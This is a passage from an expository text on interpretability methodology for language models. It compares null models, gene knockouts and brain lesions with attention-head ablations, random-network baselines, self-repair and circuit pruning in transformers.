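is zero if the feature activates on a single token, and about 3 if it spreads evenly over 20. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random copies. Only the trained networks had many features that responded to a range of tokens and still fitted their explanations well. This is roughly what one would expect if they had learned concepts and the random copies had merely passed words along.

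Random networks don't always do this well. The random copies of the smallest Pythia models got relatively low scores. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In another study they cite, of models trained on chess games, autoencoders found much more structure in the trained networks than in random ones. Researchers therefore have to run the comparison for their own network and method.

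### What would have arisen anyway

Evolutionary biologists make the same kind of comparison with a null model, which predicts what would happen without selection. In *The Frailty of Adaptive Hypotheses for the Origins of Organismal Complexity* (2007), the geneticist Michael Lynch complained that biologists too often credit selection without asking what mutation and chance could have done alone. His examples include the stretches of non-coding DNA that interrupt genes. Each one is slightly harmful because it adds sites where a mutation can do damage. Selection removes them from huge bacterial populations, but in small populations chance can outweigh such weak selection. The elaborate genomes of animals may therefore have begun as a buildup of slightly harmful DNA that selection was too weak to remove.

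A null model can also give an exact prediction. In a population of *N* animals, each with two copies of the genome, a mutation that makes no difference to survival starts as one copy among 2*N*. Its chance of eventually replacing all the others is 1/(2*N*). If such mutations arise at a rate *u* per copy in each generation, the number that arise and go on to spread through the whole population is

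2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

DNA that doesn't matter should change at the mutation rate, however large the population. DNA that changes much more slowly is probably useful. Graur's estimate of the share of the human genome that selection protects is based on this sort of comparison.

Lynch's null model leaves out selection but keeps mutation and chance, whereas a network with random weights is a cruder comparison because it leaves out training altogether. If a feature appears in the trained network but not in the random one, training made a difference, but the feature could still be a side effect of learning something else. A closer equivalent to Lynch's model is a network trained normally on data where the supposed benefit is absent. Adebayo and colleagues did this in a second test by training image classifiers on shuffled labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons,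 such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint.

The paper also recommends making the comparison with many random networks. If *k* out of *B* of them give a result at least as strong as the trained network's, then

*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1)

is a valid estimate of how often chance would do as well. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

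If a random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of learning, but the match doesn't show that the labels are false or that the trained network learned nothing. Heap and colleagues raise this point. Suppose the input is a mixture **x** = *D***z** of a few active properties **z**. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**, a mixture of the same properties along new directions. An autoencoder that recovers **z** from a random network has described real structure that came from the text.

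Two papers from 2026 extend these baselines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the network trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Explanations of this autoencoder's features were 88 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary autoencoder and 50 percent for guessing. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because a direction within this limit can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, which left the autoencoder plenty of room to learn. When they froze the part that decides which inputs activate each feature, only about 30 percent of the features had explanations that were more than 70 percent accurate.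 Their test on artificial data provides stronger evidence. They built the data from 3,200 known directions, and in the more realistic version, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those directions while accounting for 71 percent of the variation.

Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from a different seed and see which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that features from a GPT-2 with random weights can get high explanation scores, but finds that those features don't recur. A feature that does recur is therefore better evidence of something in the network, though the test doesn't show what the network uses it for.

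### Many circuits that pass the same test

Several incompatible labels may also fit the same circuit perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 different ways, all consistent with its activations.

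They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. The usual test is to give those neurons the values they had for a different input and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 arrangements that passed every time. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that even networks that have learned nothing can pass this test. Given a flexible enough way of matching activations to an algorithm's steps, randomly initialised networks passed more than 80 percent of the time. Swapping in values from another input can also mislead by activating pathways that are normally dormant.

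XOR is an extreme case because its four possible inputs put few constraints on an explanation. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. But it rose steeply with the size of the network. The last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count all the valid circuits in a language model, so it is unclear how bad the problem is there.

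Méloux and colleagues point out that some users don't need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control the network can use any circuit that works. But a researcher who wants to know why training produced a circuit must first identify that circuit, and hasn't done so if 85 circuits pass the test.

### Four checks, in order

A researcher can apply these checks to the quotation head before ablating anything. It helps to first write the label as a claim that could turn out false, as Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos urged in 2020.

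1. Test the label on held-out text, meaning text that played no part in choosing it. Sample the full range of the head's attention, including weak and middling cases.
2. Test inputs where the label says the head should not respond, such as quotations that have already closed. Then collect cases where the head does respond and count how many the label covers.
3. Repeat both tests on a different kind of text. If the label came from novels, try news reports and computer code. A label that holds only for novels may still be useful, but it should mention novels.
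4. Run the same procedure on untrained networks, including the search that turned up the head. If the researcher picked the best of 144 heads, the fair comparison is with the best of 144 heads in each untrained network.

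## What gene knockouts and brain lesions show about function

Even a label that passes all four checks describes only what makes a component respond. To find out whether the network needs the component, a researcher has to remove it. Geneticists and neuroscientists have disabled parts of living things for well over a century, and have learned that removing a part can cause damage that has little to do with its job, or no visible damage even though it had one.

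### Disable a part and see what fails

In a knockout or lesion study, a researcher disables a gene or brain region, looks for something the animal can no longer do, and concludes that the disabled part helps to do it. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say almost nothing except "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and linked that region to speaking. A century later, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who could hardly form lasting new memories after a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat epilepsy. They inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming such memories. As *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* points out, the method's main strength is that it can reveal causes. Its weakness with human patients is that their brains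 may have been abnormal before the damage, as H.M.'s presumably was.

In laboratory animals, researchers can choose what to disable and for how long. A lesion destroys brain tissue permanently, whereas silencing shuts it down temporarily with a drug or light. A knockout is a mutation that stops a gene from working, usually from the start of the animal's life. A knockdown leaves the gene intact but interferes with its messenger RNA, the working copy that a cell reads to make a protein. Ablation in a trained network is most like silencing or a knockdown, because it happens suddenly and the remaining weights don't change in response.

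### The radio that howls

The psychologist Richard Gregory explained the basic difficulty in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961). Removing any of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't show that their function is to prevent howling. A radio typically howls when an amplifier picks up its own output. The missing resistor may only have kept a voltage at the right level, and the remaining parts produce the howl.

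Gregory thought neurologists were wrong to conclude from a new symptom after brain damage that the lost tissue had been suppressing it. In a 2006 interview, *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, he explained that removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

A little notation makes this point easier to use. Let *f*(A, R) be how well an animal performs a task when it has part A and the rest of the animal is in its normal state, R. Once A is gone, the rest settles into some other state, R′, so the animal's performance is *f*(∅, R′). The damage that a researcher measures is the sum of two quantities:

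direct loss = *f*(A, R) − *f*(∅, R)

knock-on change = *f*(∅, R) − *f*(∅, R′)

The direct loss is what the animal would suffer if every other part kept working as before. The knock-on change is positive if disturbance to other parts adds to the loss, and negative if other parts compensate. Suppose removing part A lowers an animal's score from 90 to 60. The experiment shows only the total loss of 30 points, which could be 10 points lost directly and 20 through disturbance elsewhere, or 50 points lost directly with other parts making up 20.

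### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Removing a component can suggest the wrong job for it even when the removal causes no knock-on changes, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know what every transistor on it does, so the answers could be checked. Jonas and Kording ran an exact simulation of the chip, removed one transistor at a time, and tested whether the chip could still start each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

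Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, 1,565 could be removed individually without affecting any game, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. A neuroscientist who found a brain cell whose loss abolished one behaviour and spared two others might conclude that the cell was for that behaviour. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that a transistor was for Donkey Kong if removing it stopped only that game.

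Jonas and Kording found that Donkey Kong won't start without certain transistors that the other games can start without, but they call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program might use. One game may need a particular operation to start while the others happen not to. Donkey Kong does depend on these transistors, but it is false that their function is to run Donkey Kong.

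The experiment tested only games, so it could describe transistors only in terms of games. Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals might have revealed more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They add that neuroscientists can rarely do the equivalent, because almost any animal behaviour uses many abilities at once. A fourth program might depend on some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing.

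### Silenced and destroyed

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard found a case of knock-on damage in rats trained to press a lever in a certain pattern. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into a part of the motor cortex involved in moving the paws, the rats could no longer perform the task. This suggested that these neurons helped to produce the pattern. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* recounts that Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area with a toxin. Ten days later the rat could still press the lever correctly, although it had not practised since the damage. The same thing happened with more rats.

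The laboratory found an explanation in zebra finches, reported in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015). A small area of the finch brain called Nif sends signals to HVC, an area essential for song. Silencing Nif ruined the birds' songs, although birds can sing after losing Nif permanently. Silencing Nif also disturbed activity in HVC. After a lesion, HVC recovered within days, and the song recovered with it. In the notation above, most of the damage from silencing was knock-on change.

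Neurologists have long called a related effect diaschisis, from the Greek for "shocked throughout". *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* describes it as a loss of activity in one brain region because that region has suddenly stopped receiving signals from another.

*Singing activity-driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* notes that lesions of Nif in adult birds also disrupt the song for hours to days, though people sometimes retell the finch result as if only silencing did damage. The two methods give different results mainly because researchers often test silenced animals immediately and lesioned animals later. Ablating a network component allows no such later test, so measuring the loss after an ablation is like listening to a finch just after silencing Nif.

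An animal's recovery after losing a part also doesn't prove that the part had no role. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals. Some HVC activity was still abnormal, so the birds had probably found a somewhat different way to produce the old song. The rats are stronger evidence that the missing tissue was never necessary, because they recovered without practice, but their brains still had ten days to adjust.

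### Knockouts that do no harm

When geneticists disable a gene, they often see no effect. In 2002, Guri Giaever and colleagues reported deleting nearly every gene in baker's yeast, one at a time, and finding that fewer than a fifth were essential for growth in a rich medium. In *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (2008), Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues grew the deletion strains under hundreds of chemical and environmental stresses, and 97 percent of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition. Many deletions had seemed harmless only because the yeast had been grown in favorable laboratory conditions.

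Duplicate genes can also hide the effect of a knockout. If two genes make similar proteins in the same cells, an animal may do well with either one. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly make up for an ablated attention head, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

The mutation itself may also prompt the animal to compensate for the lost gene. Andrea Rossi and colleagues found this in 2015 while studying *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene involved in blood vessel growth. Knocking the gene down caused severe vessel malformations, but fish with a mutation that disabled it had no obvious defects. Biologists had largely blamed such mismatches on the knockdown chemicals, which can harm an embryo in ways unrelated to the target gene, as *Genotype to Phenotype* explains. To test this, Rossi and colleagues also gave the knockdown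 chemical to the mutants. If toxicity alone caused the malformations, the mutants should have been affected as much as normal fish, but they were less sensitive.

The mutants also had more active genes for Emilins, proteins in the material that surrounds cells. The knockdown fish did not, and giving them extra Emilin reduced their defects. This suggests that the knockdown was the better guide to what *egfl7* does in a normal fish, because the knockout had also changed the activity of other genes.

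In other cases too, a related gene compensates for the one that was lost. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure* describes zebrafish with a mutation in a gene for actin, a protein that muscles need to contract. The fish have only mild muscle defects because a related actin gene becomes more active. When researchers knock the gene down instead, no related gene becomes more active and the muscles are severely weak. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a compensating gene in worms that normally works mainly in tissues other than the intestine. In the mutants, it switches on in the intestine, where the worm had lost the original gene.

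In these cases, the trigger for compensation seems to be the faulty messenger RNA rather than the missing protein. Mutations often produce messenger RNA with a premature stop signal, which cells break down. A 2017 review, *Genetic compensation*, describes two mutations in the same zebrafish gene. The milder mutation led to more breakdown, and when researchers blocked the breakdown, the fish got worse. In 2019, Mohamed El-Brolosy and colleagues tested this more directly with mutants that produced no messenger RNA from the gene. These animals had none to break down, and they didn't compensate. Some of them had defects that geneticists had missed in the earlier mutants.

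Two knockouts that both eliminate a protein can suggest different functions for it. The apparent function may also depend on when a researcher looks. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports compensation among a family of related genes in human nerve cells, but only early in the cells' development.

### What each remedy rules out

Biologists kept using knockouts and lesions, but added experiments to rule out particular mistakes. In a rescue experiment, they put a working copy of the gene back into the mutant. If the defect disappears, it was caused by losing that gene, not by a stray mutation elsewhere or a toxic chemical. A rescue doesn't solve Gregory's problem, because putting the resistor back also stops the howling. Putting back an altered copy of the gene is more informative. If the protein is an enzyme, for instance, the researcher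 can disable only the part that drives the chemical reaction. If the altered protein fails to rescue the animal but the normal one succeeds, the animal probably needs the reaction.

Double knockouts deal with duplicates and other backups. The classic example is a pair of mouse genes, *MyoD* and *Myf5*. Mice that lack either gene still form skeletal muscle, which might suggest that neither matters much. When Michael Rudnicki and colleagues bred mice without both in 1993, the animals had no skeletal muscle and died soon after birth. If *D*(A) is the damage from removing A alone and *D*(AB) the damage from removing A and B together, the sign of a backup is a large positive value of

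*D*(AB) − *D*(A) − *D*(B)

The same approach works in the brain. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Losing either causes a temporary deficit, but losing both causes a lasting one. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice that had to remember which movement to make next. After researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its normal activity quickly returned. When they silenced both sides, normal activity did not return before the mouse had to move, which suggests that each side could restore the other's activity.

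An animal may cope without a part because another part takes over, so its coping doesn't show that the first part has no role. A double knockout can reveal that role by disabling both parts, but it is hard to know which pairs to test. A model with only 144 attention heads has 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs, and some functions may have more than one backup, so even testing every pair could miss them.

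Researchers can also choose the age at which an animal loses a gene. They usually place a short marker sequence on each side of the gene and give the mouse an enzyme that cuts out whatever lies between the markers. The enzyme works only once the mouse receives a drug, so the gene functions normally until then. This lets researchers distinguish what a gene does in the adult from what it does during development. Mouse embryos without the gene for huntingtin, the protein that is faulty in Huntington's disease, die well before birth. In 2016 Guohao Wang and colleagues removed the gene from adult mice and saw no obvious harm in the older ones. In a similar experiment in 2017, Paula Dietrich and colleagues found that the mice gradually developed behavioural and brain abnormalities. Adult mice therefore seem to need the gene too, but for something less urgent than embryos do.

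Timing matters for lesions as well. Silencing Nif in young finches drastically changes the song they are still learning, making it more like an infant's babbling. Ölveczky's laboratory had also found that rats without motor cortex struggled to learn the lever task, although trained rats could perform it after losing the same area. A researcher who tested only trained adults would have missed what these areas contribute to learning.

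A double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite impairments, rules out the explanation that one ability is just more fragile than the other. H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but couldn't form lasting new memories. On its own, this might mean only that lasting memories are more demanding, so any serious brain damage would affect them first. But in 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but could learn new material over the long term. If forming lasting memories were simply more demanding, K.F. should have failed at that too.

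Dissociations found in lesion studies don't prove that the brain has a separate part dedicated to each ability. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* notes that Young and colleagues had already questioned how reliable both single and double dissociations are. In the 6502 chip, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and another whose removal stops only Space Invaders make a perfect double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialised for a game.

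### Use without a date

All these remedies improve the evidence about what a part does in the animal being studied. But even an age-timed knockout covers only that animal's lifetime, so it can't show why the animal's ancestors evolved the part. Similarly, the game Donkey Kong depends on the transistors in the 6502 processor, but none of them exists because of the game, since MOS Technology released the processor in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong.

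Duck lenses pose the same problem in a living animal. They contain large amounts of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that animals use to get energy from sugar. In 1987, Graeme Wistow and colleagues discovered that ducks and crocodiles also use the enzyme as a building material for the lens. Knocking out the gene in a duck would probably damage both its eyesight and its metabolism, but it would not show which use came first or which one natural selection had favoured. Biologists know that the metabolic use is older because they compared species and found the enzyme throughout the animal kingdom, including in animals without eyes.

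## Running an ablation on a network and reading the result

A network is easier to experiment on than a finch because a researcher can remove a component, run the network on a million words, restore the component exactly and try something else. But researchers can remove a component in many ways, and the results can differ. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. When they varied the procedure on circuits that other researchers had described, seemingly minor changes had large effects on the faithfulness scores.

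### What to remove

The code has to remove the part that the researcher has in mind, and it sometimes doesn't. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In every layer, each head *h* produces a list of numbers **z**ₕ, and the layer adds up the heads' contributions:

*W*₁**z**₁ + *W*₂**z**₂ + … + *W*₁₂**z**₁₂

Each *W* is a table of weights. To ablate head 3, a researcher should replace **z**₃. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) found existing code that instead set a twelfth of the numbers in the final sum to zero. Each of those numbers mixes all 12 heads, so the code removed a little of every head's contribution.

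Huang compared the two versions on a simple copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still damaged the model and produced a ranking, so its output would not have revealed the mistake.

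A researcher can also cut a single connection by replacing a head's output only in the input to one later head. This tests a narrower claim than replacing the output everywhere, which changes what every later part of the network receives. If the claim is just that the model depends on the quotation head, the researcher should replace that head's output everywhere.

### What to put in its place

Something has to take the place of the component's output, and the replacement can do damage of its own. Suppose the quotation head outputs 11 when a quotation is open and 9 when none is. (A real head outputs many numbers, but one is enough here.) There are several common replacements:

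- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. The later layers never received a 0 from this head in training and may rely on getting something near 10, so their predictions could get worse even on text without quotations.
- Mean ablation uses the average, which is 10 if both cases are equally common. This gives no hint of whether a quotation is open, and is much closer to the usual values.
- Resample ablation uses the head's output on some other text. Both 9 and 11 are familiar values, but a 9 in the middle of a quotation is false information, which may do more harm than having none.

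Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the damage from losing information "deletion" and the damage from the intruding value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

*a*\* = the *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal prediction for text *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two are. Because *a*\* is the same for every text, it carries no information about any of them. A randomly drawn replacement does the average of the damage its possible values would do, which can't be less than the damage done by the least harmful value. So no replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less damage than *a*\*, and any damage beyond that of *a*\* must come from spoofing.

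Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, the model should supply "Mary" as the next word. They ablated each attention head and each of the blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. For the median component, ablation with the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as ablation with zero, 33.0 percent as much as with the mean and 17.7 percent as much as with resampling. Typically, at least two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation did not come from lost information. The true shares may be higher, because even the best constant can disrupt later layers a little.

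The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a more careful procedure, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the best constant, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

Replacing a head's output with the best constant doesn't suit every question. If a head adds the same useful amount to every text, a constant can supply that amount, and the ablation will show no damage. This would show that the model doesn't need any information from the head, but not that it could do without the head. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence, though the measured damage would also include the effects of spoofing. Reporting both results gives readers a better idea of what the model needs.

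### Text, measure and control

Replacing a component's output with its average removes only the information that varies across the averaged texts. If the researcher averages the quotation head's output over text that is always inside a quotation, the average is 11, and the ablation changes nothing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Mary and John task, in which every sentence repeats one name and the model has to notice the repetition to choose the other. Averaging over those sentences would keep the information that a name was repeated, so the paper used averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

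The performance measure must be able to register an ablation's effect. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying questions right and none of a set of addition questions. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it couldn't show that an ablation had made the model worse at addition. On the copying task, removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which registers changes in both cases.

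The researcher also has to compare the damage with the damage from removing other components of the same size. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of 1,000 draws of either kind matched the chosen five. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies the same control to 75 circuits, comparing each with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

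A stricter test gave weaker evidence for Huang's heads. If they matter for copying in particular, ablating them should hurt copying more than addition. It did, by 0.139, but 7.8 percent of random sets of heads showed a gap at least as large, and that share rose to 27.4 percent in a larger run. GPT-2 small depends on these heads when it copies, but they may do general work that copying happens to need, like the Donkey Kong transistors. Huang also used only zero ablation. Zeroing the random heads too controls for the usual amount of spoofing, but zeroing the chosen five could be unusually disruptive.

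A full dependence claim about the quotation head would state all these choices, as in "Replacing this head's output with its average over matched text, half of it inside quotations, lowers the log-probability of the closing quotation mark by 0.4, compared with 0.05 for other heads in the same layer. The replacement has little effect on closing brackets."

### When the damage is smaller than expected

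Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John task to 26 heads. Three of them, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. The team measured performance with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong one by only 5 percent. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the team called eight of these backup name movers.

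This is self-repair, in which the remaining components partly make up for an ablation. Self-repair happens within a single run of the network while the weights stay the same, whereas genetic compensation in zebrafish changes which genes are active. Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

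McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and some later blocks of neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2.

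McGrath and colleagues suggested that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope without it. They described this explanation as conjecture, and it could easily become a just-so story. Self-repair may be a by-product of something else, even though it looks like something a network would be built to do.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also assumed at first that models were repairing themselves intentionally. They ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and measured how much the logit of the correct next token fell. They compared this drop with the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired, but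 the amount varied enormously from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes improved the model's prediction.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of one model, where no later heads or neurons could respond. It came from normalisation, a fixed step that divides the network's final activations by their overall size. Let *S* be that size before the ablation and *S*′ the size afterwards. Then

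change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and *S* is 2 percent larger than *S*′. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. This drop is almost two-fifths smaller than the expected 0.5 because the division made everything else slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn that the figure is rough. Zero ablation tends to change the overall size most, which is another reason to be careful with it.

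Some other self-repair occurs because a later component stops suppressing the ablated component's effect. Suppose a head raises a token's logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This would count as 70 percent self-repair, but nothing has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair. Some attention heads have a similar effect through copy suppression, which lowers the score of a word that earlier parts of the network have promoted.

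Layers may counteract each other even when nobody intervenes on the network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just added. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The pattern appeared only later in training. It doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

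A simpler explanation is that those heads are ordinary name-copying heads. Rushing and Nanda point out that they copy names in other kinds of text without any ablation. In the Mary and John sentences, they may not copy the name because an earlier head has already done so. If so, "backup" describes what happens in the experiment but not why the heads exist.

### Two heads that cover for each other

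Redundancy can make important heads look useless when a researcher ablates them one at a time. Suppose a model closes 90 percent of quotations with heads A and B both intact. Ablating either head alone leaves the rate at 90 percent, but ablating both lowers it to 40 percent.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, give such heads credit. Start with neither head and add them back one at a time. If A comes first, it adds 50 points, and if it comes after B, it adds nothing. A's Shapley value is the average over the possible orders:

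½ × (90 − 40) + ½ × (90 − 90) = 25

B also gets 25, and the two values add up to the 50 points that the heads are worth together. With more heads, the average runs over every possible order of adding them. The number of orders quickly becomes too large to compute them all, so researchers would have to estimate the average from a random sample.

A Shapley value can hide how the heads work together, however. In each case below, both heads have a value of 25:

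| How the heads work | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Extra damage from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Each adds its own share | 90 | 65 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | −50 |

The last column is the measure geneticists use for double knockouts, *D*(AB) − *D*(A) − *D*(B). A researcher with only two or three candidate components should report the whole row, since it contains all the information in the Shapley values and more.

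For larger groups, it is hard to know which sets to ablate. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether performance fell equally. If the circuit had missed a redundant part, the full model would perform better than the circuit after the removal. The two performed similarly when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes, such as all the name movers. Then the team searched for sets that would make the circuit and the full model perform differently, and found some with a gap as large as 87 percent of the model's normal performance, which showed that the circuit was still missing something.

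### Sorting every head at once

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tackle the problem of combinations by adjusting all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They use gradient descent to find the gates that make the model best at a given task, fitting them once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head whose gate stays high both times is facilitating, because the model does better with it. A head whose gate stays low both times is interfering, and one whose gate follows the push is irrelevant.

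The researchers tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights and repeated the fitting ten times for each model and task. For questions about syntax, on average about 63 percent of heads were irrelevant and 26 percent were facilitating. For mathematics, the figures were 39 and 53 percent. When the researchers ablated heads in order of their scores, performance mostly changed as the labels predicted.

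But the labels often changed when they fitted the gates again. In one model with 3 billion weights, 72.8 percent of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one of the ten runs, but only 0.7 percent were in all ten. The model was the same each time, so the difference came from which other heads the fitting had kept. Many combinations of heads do the task well enough, and a head that is essential in one combination may be unnecessary in another. The labels were more stable for mathematics, where 18.3 percent of the same model's heads were facilitating in every run.

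Nam and colleagues present these classes as causal roles, but in the terms used here they are conditional claims about dependence. An "irrelevant" head is one the model can do without as long as certain other heads remain. Turning a gate down to 0 is also a form of zero ablation, so some heads may count as facilitating only because a zero output disrupts later layers. A researcher who uses the method should fit the gates many times and report how often each head falls into each class.

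### Circuits made by the pruning

The search for a good combination can also produce a circuit that the original network never used. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how well the rest performs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this with mean ablation and the score

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

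where *m* is performance on the task with only the named parts working normally. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. It doesn't mean that the whole model gets its answers the same way.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models as far as they could while keeping performance on one task, and found small circuits that people could understand. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main steps with small models trained on simple stories. The circuits again looked sensible, but Drori found several signs that they did not match what the models had been doing.

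Pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model never learned. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No story would have taught a model this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The circuit for choosing the right pronoun, a task the model had learned, needed about 10 parts. The original model presumably distinguished male from female names, and the rest of the rule came from the choice of which parts to delete.

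Individual parts also behaved differently in the pruned circuits than in the full model. A neuron-like unit that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names in one circuit. In another circuit, a head that had focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence. A description of these parts based on the pruned circuits would have been wrong even about their activity in the full model.

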